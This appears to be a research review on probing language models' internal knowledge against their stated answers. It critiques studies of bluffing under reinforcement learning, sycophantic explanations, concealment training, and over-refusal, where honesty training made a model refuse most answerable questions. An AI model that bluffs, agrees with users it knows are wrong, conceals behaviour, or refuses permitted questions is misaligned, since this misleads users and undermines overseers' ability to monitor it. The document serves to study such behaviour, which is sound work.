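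An intervention may fail because the model computed its answer in an earlier layer, because it uses a copy of the information at a different token, or because the intervention was too weak. A failure is evidence that the model does not use this direction, at this point, for this answer. A good case that the model doesn't use the information at all would require failures across many layers, tokens and directions, and even then the information might be present but unused.

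### Which models the tests cover

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, because probing and steering require access to the activations. The quirky models have at most 12 billion parameters, and the models in the steering comparison are of similar size. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained all have 27 billion.

Cooney and colleagues also tested detection of prompted lying in 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Detection improved with the models' general capability, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 depending on the detector. They did not test whether detection of trained lying also improves with capability. For closed models, they cite Wang and colleagues, who found that an instruction-trained probe performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

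## Measuring how the gap changes when a model is trained

A model trained to be more honest should state more of what it knows, which would narrow the stated-versus-known gap. But the measured gap depends on the probe's errors as well as the model's, and training can change both, so a narrower gap after training doesn't necessarily mean the model has become more honest.

### The same gap with and without hidden knowledge

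Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions. Its output is right on 600 of them and a probe is right on 800, so the gap is 200. The two might overlap like this:

| | Probe right | Probe wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output right | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| Output wrong | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The gap is 200 questions, which is the 250 that only the probe got right minus the 50 that only the output got right. With this overlap, sampling alone gives the gap a 95% margin of error of about 32 questions either way.

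Not all of the 250 can be counted as hidden knowledge, because guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right. A probe with no information about the 400 questions the output got wrong would still be right on about 200 of them. If the probe reads the answer to *k* of these questions and guesses the rest, then k + (400 − k)/2 = 250, so *k*, the number of hidden answers, is about 100.

Suppose instead that a probe is right on all 600 questions the output gets right and guesses on the other 400. It scores about 600 + 200 = 800, so the gap is again 200, even though the probe has no hidden answers to read. The gap exists because the output scores zero, by definition, on the questions it got wrong, and guessing does better. Tossing a coin on those 400 questions would also raise the output's score to about 800. The probe gets its extra 200 right by luck, so a second probe that guessed independently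 would be right on a different half.

The two cases differ in the probe's accuracy on the questions the output got wrong, which is 62.5% in the first and 50% in the second. Even 62.5% is only an upper limit on hidden knowledge in the strict sense, because a misplaced answer threshold could account for some of that accuracy.

### Comparing two gaps

A probe can miss information that the activations contain. Call the score of a perfect probe the model's knowledge, and the amount by which the actual probe falls below it the shortfall. Then

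measured gap = knowledge − output score − shortfall,

and therefore

change in gap = change in knowledge − change in output score − change in shortfall.

Even a mediocre probe measures the change correctly if its shortfall is the same before and after training, because the shortfall cancels. But training changes the activations the probe reads, so the shortfall may change too.

Suppose honesty training raises the output from 600 to 750. The old probe scores 700 on the changed model, and a new probe, fitted to the changed model's activations, scores 820:

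| | Before training | After, old probe | After, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 800 | 700 | 820 |
| Output | 600 | 750 | 750 |
| Gap | 200 | −50 | 70 |

The gap falls by 250 and changes sign with the old probe, but falls by only 130 and stays positive with the refitted one. The model and its answers are the same in both columns, so the difference of 120 comes entirely from the choice of probe. The gap is negative with the old probe because that probe misses correct answers that the model gives, not because the model states more than it knows.

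### What each probe holds constant

A frozen probe keeps its weights and its cutoff, so any change in its scores comes from the activations. But the activations can shift along the probe's direction without losing information. Suppose true statements score 1 and false ones −1, with the cutoff at 0. If training adds 1.5 to every score, true statements score 2.5 and false ones 0.5. The frozen probe now classifies every false statement as true, although its AUROC is still 1.

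Training can also rotate the direction a probe needs to read. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared directions for separating reasoning from memorisation before and after reinforcement learning. Their cosine similarity averaged about 0.45 across layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. A low cosine is a good reason to check whether the old probe still works, but it doesn't prove that the probe has stopped working, since Ying and colleagues showed that probes at right angles can agree on actual statements.

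Refitting a probe keeps the method and the labelled statements constant but lets the direction change. This tests whether a linear probe can still find the information anywhere in the activations, but the new probe can also learn features that training has added. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fine-tuned five models on wrong answers and fitted probes to separate honest from dishonest conditions. The best AUROCs on the original models ranged from 0.725 to 0.838, and fine-tuning raised them by 0.162 to 0.275. The paper cautions that the probes may be detecting traces of the fine-tuning, so the rise doesn't show that the models represent honesty more strongly.

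Using both probes guards against both problems, provided that neither was used in the training. A probe used as a training target, as in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), is no longer an independent measure of the result.

### Three reasons for a narrower gap

A gap in accuracy can narrow because the model states more of what it knows, because its threshold for giving an answer has moved, or because the probe reads the changed model less well. AUROC, measured before and after training on the same held-out questions, can separate these cases. It has to cover the output's logit margin as well as both probes:

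| Reason for the narrower gap | Logit margin | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model states more of what it knew | rises | steady | steady |
| The answer threshold moved | steady | steady | steady |
| The frozen probe reads the model less well | steady | falls | steady |

If both probes fall, the model may have lost the information or may now encode it in a form a linear probe can't read. If the margin and the refitted probe both rise, the model may have learned new facts, so the test questions should cover facts that the honesty training did not teach.

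The overlap table offers another check. In the example, the output gained 150 correct answers. If it lost none and the gains fell at random among the 400 questions it had got wrong, about 94 would be among the 250 of those questions that the probe had got right. A much larger number would suggest that the model had started to state what the probe was reading, though those 250 questions may just be easier to learn.

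### Refusing more of everything

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, after which it often invented answers to unanswerable questions instead of declining them. Both kinds of probe for whether a question was answerable, those fitted to the fine-tuned model and those carried over from the original, kept a high AUROC. Further training on examples of honest refusal restored much of the lost honesty within 60 steps. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model could still recognise unanswerable questions and had lost only the ability to say so.

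The probe results support the first half of that conclusion. The quick recovery is weaker evidence, because the model may just have learned to refuse more often. The table gives results for FalseQA, which was also used for the probes, and for questions about nonexistent concepts. F1 is high when the model refuses most of the unanswerable questions and few of the answerable ones. The difference is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, in percentage points.

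| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | FalseQA, F1 | FalseQA, difference | Nonexistent concepts, F1 | Nonexistent concepts, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on HotpotQA | 56.5 | 23.3 | 35.5 | 13.8 |
| Then trained to refuse | 68.6 | 20.9 | 68.3 | 8.9 |
| Neurons restored instead | 68.3 | 17.6 | 71.9 | 35.8 |

Training to refuse almost doubled F1 on nonexistent concepts, but the model became worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question has an F1 of 66.7, and the figures imply that refusals of answerable questions rose from about 10% to 89%. The F1 gain came almost entirely from a lower threshold for refusing. On a third dataset, the difference between the two kinds of question rose from 17.1 to 32.5 points, so the training sometimes helped the model discriminate.

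The last row shows Shi and colleagues' own method, which restores the neurons that matter most for honesty to their pre-fine-tuning values and then adjusts them slightly. The method greatly improved discrimination on nonexistent concepts but reduced it on FalseQA, although the F1 score alone would have shown an improvement on both.

### Truth still separable after honesty collapses

Reinforcement learning can also move a threshold towards dishonesty. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic problems consisting of facts, rules and a goal, and asked whether the goal was derivable. The model earned a reward for "underivable" only if it listed everything that did follow and a checker accepted the list. Answering "derivable" without a valid proof always earned a fixed amount, so the model could bluff.

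If the reward for an accepted list is 1.1 times the reward for the bluff and the model gets its lists right 77% of the time, the average reward for honesty is only 0.85 times the reward for bluffing. Training then tends to favour the bluff. In ten runs honesty collapsed, meaning that the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the underivable problems.

A probe fitted before this training still separated the two kinds of problem in all ten models, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. Each underivable problem differed from a derivable one by a single term in one rule, which left few surface cues. But with its original cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable, the same mistake the model now made in its output. Because the probe and the output became less accurate together, someone comparing their accuracies might have concluded that the model no longer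 knew the answers. In the runs that stayed honest or recovered, the same probe was 91% to 99.6% accurate.

Bottman and Oblomkov describe the collapse as bluffing because the model still represents the truth. That is reasonable, but the probe's AUROC doesn't show that the knowledge is missing from the output. When they measured the starting model, a training step on one problem moved the verdict on every problem by almost the same amount, as if it shifted a single bias. If the collapse is mostly such a shift, the output's logit margin may also still rank the problems correctly.

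### A gap between two readings of one probe

Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, read the same truth direction twice, once when the model processes a claim under neutral conditions and once when it generates an explanation for a user who is wrong. This avoids subtracting an output score from a probe score, which is on a different scale.

They first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a longer list of features, most of them zero. They then train a linear probe on prompts that ask whether a proposed answer is correct. For each question *x*,

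H(x) = T(x) − F(x).

T is the probe's reading of the true answer under the neutral prompt. F is its average reading over the explanation the model writes after a user has suggested a wrong answer. Both are measured in standard deviations from their average over all the questions. If T is 1 and F is −0.5, the gap H is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, which suggests that the explanation departs from what the model represents as true.

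The test was whether H could identify the runs in which the model agreed with the user. The baseline used the probabilities of the two possible verdicts before the model wrote its explanation. The table gives AUROCs with 90% intervals:

| Model | H | Output baseline | H, only where the probe accepts the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.73 (0.69 to 0.78) | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.47) | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.80) |
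| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.55 (0.49 to 0.61) | 0.45 (0.39 to 0.52) | 0.55 (0.49 to 0.61) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 (0.52 to 0.65) | 0.50 (0.43 to 0.56) | 0.56 (0.48 to 0.63) |

Only the result for Gemma is clearly better than guessing in both tests. H's lead over the baseline on Qwen is smaller than it looks, because reversing the baseline's ranking would raise its score from 0.45 to 0.55, about the same as H's. Each model had between 51 and 400 usable examples.

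The comparison also favours H because F averages over everything the model writes, including the verdict on the final line, while the baseline uses only the prompt. H's input therefore includes the answer it is supposed to predict, which makes AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.74 rather low.

The last column is meant to isolate cases where the model knows that the user is wrong, but it only requires the probe to accept the true answer, not to reject the user's false one. A probe that accepted every claim would therefore count the model as knowing everything. Shiromani and colleagues warn that the probe may have learned features of their prompt template and that H should not be read as a measure of belief. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truth were barely better than guessing on sycophantic lies, which is another reason to doubt a probe trained on neutral prompts here.

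The average H also can't show how a model changes during training. T and F both average zero over the questions, so H does too, whether the model is honest or always agrees with the user. Comparing checkpoints would require keeping the first model's averages and standard deviations, which can go out of date just as a frozen probe's cutoff can.

### One set of probes across checkpoints

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, applied one fixed set of probes to a series of trained models. They trained models on invented documents about a fictional AI company and measured a side effect in which the models began to treat other invented things as real. They compared training the chat model directly with training the base model and adding the resulting weight changes to the chat model.

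The researchers fitted one logistic regression probe per layer of the unmodified model, using 1,600 statements about cities, translations, number comparisons and general facts. When trained on three topics and tested on the fourth, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.947 on Qwen3-14B, though the worst result was 0.615. The researchers then applied the frozen probes to statements such as "Narnia exists in the real world".

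They also checked whether the frozen probes still worked on ordinary true and false statements in each changed model. This check estimates the change in shortfall, which most comparisons don't do. In chat format without a system prompt, the average AUROC was 0.978 on the unmodified Qwen model, 0.949 after the indirect method and 0.899 after direct training. The probes' performance therefore fell more on the directly trained models, which may explain part of the difference between the two methods.

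Nutter and colleagues recognise that training may shift the probes' calibration, which AUROC can't detect. One of their main probe measures depends on calibration, because it subtracts the average score for made-up things from the average for real ones. After direct training, the average score for real things fell from 76% to 60%, and the average for made-up things rose from 45% to 50%. This move towards the middle could mean that either the model or the probe distinguishes the two less clearly. In the model's own answers, however, the probability given to real things hardly changed, while the probability given to made-up things rose from about 6% to 60%.

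A second round of training taught the models to conceal their behaviour, using either KTO, which learns from good and bad examples, or supervised fine-tuning. The table shows results for the directly trained Qwen models. The two output columns give the difference, in percentage points, between real and made-up things. The last column gives the frozen probes' AUROC for distinguishing real things from made-up and fictional ones.

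| Stage | Output probabilities | Sampled replies | Frozen probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 85.6 | 95–98 | 0.844 |
| After the invented documents | 31.5 | 40.3 | 0.649 |
| After concealment training with KTO | 44.1 | 50.8 | 0.751 |
| After concealment training with supervised fine-tuning | 55.7 | 90.5 | 0.907 |

In the last row, the frozen probes do better than they did on the model they were fitted to. The model still seems to confuse real and invented things much more than it did originally when measured by its output probabilities, but seems to have almost recovered when measured by its sampled replies. Whether the output has fallen behind the probes therefore depends largely on how the output is measured.

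### Probe scores as retained knowledge

The same difficulties affect comparisons between models of different sizes. *LUMOS* studies OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so its researchers can check that a fact's subject appeared in training. This check shows what the model saw but not what it retained. To measure retention, the paper trains a new linear probe for each model and takes the average score the probe gives to correct answers.

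For subjects that appeared only once in the training data, this score was 84% in the 7-billion-parameter model, while multiple-choice accuracy was 54%. The paper presents the difference as evidence that the model encodes rare facts it fails to express. But the score averages the probe's outputs only over correct answers, so a probe that gave 0.84 to every answer, right or wrong, would also score 84%.

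*LUMOS* acknowledges that its measures are not directly comparable and therefore compares ranks across conditions. Ranks don't solve the problem, because the probe averages are so close together that two points separate 9th place from 18th. A better comparison uses another of its measures, a version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe that picks one of the four options, just as the model does:

| Facts | Model | Output accuracy | Average probe score | Accuracy of the probe's choice |
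|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 7B | 53.6 | 84.3 | 75.7 |
| Rare | 13B | 60.9 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Rare | 32B | 68.2 | 84.3 | 79.4 |
| Common | 7B | 86.5 | 82.3 | 90.8 |
| Common | 13B | 87.7 | 82.8 | 91.3 |
| Common | 32B | 92.2 | 72.3 | 93.0 |

On this measure, the gap for rare facts narrows from 22 points to 17 and then 11, which supports the paper's claim that larger models express more of what they encode. Some of the narrowing may come from sampling. Output accuracy is an average over 11 answers, ten of them drawn at random, while the probe is scored on a single choice. The 7B model gave its most common answer to questions about rare facts 74% of the time and the 32B model 82%, so random variation probably lowered the smaller model's output accuracy more.

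On common facts, the average probe score makes the 32B model appear to have retained less than the 7B model, even though it answers more questions correctly. Adding five example questions to the prompt raised the 32B model's average on these facts from 72.3 to 87.0, although its weights had not changed and its accuracy stayed at about 92%. The scores are therefore too sensitive to the prompt to support the proposal in *LUMOS* that a low internal score and a wrong answer together confirm that a fact from the training data has gone from the model's weights.
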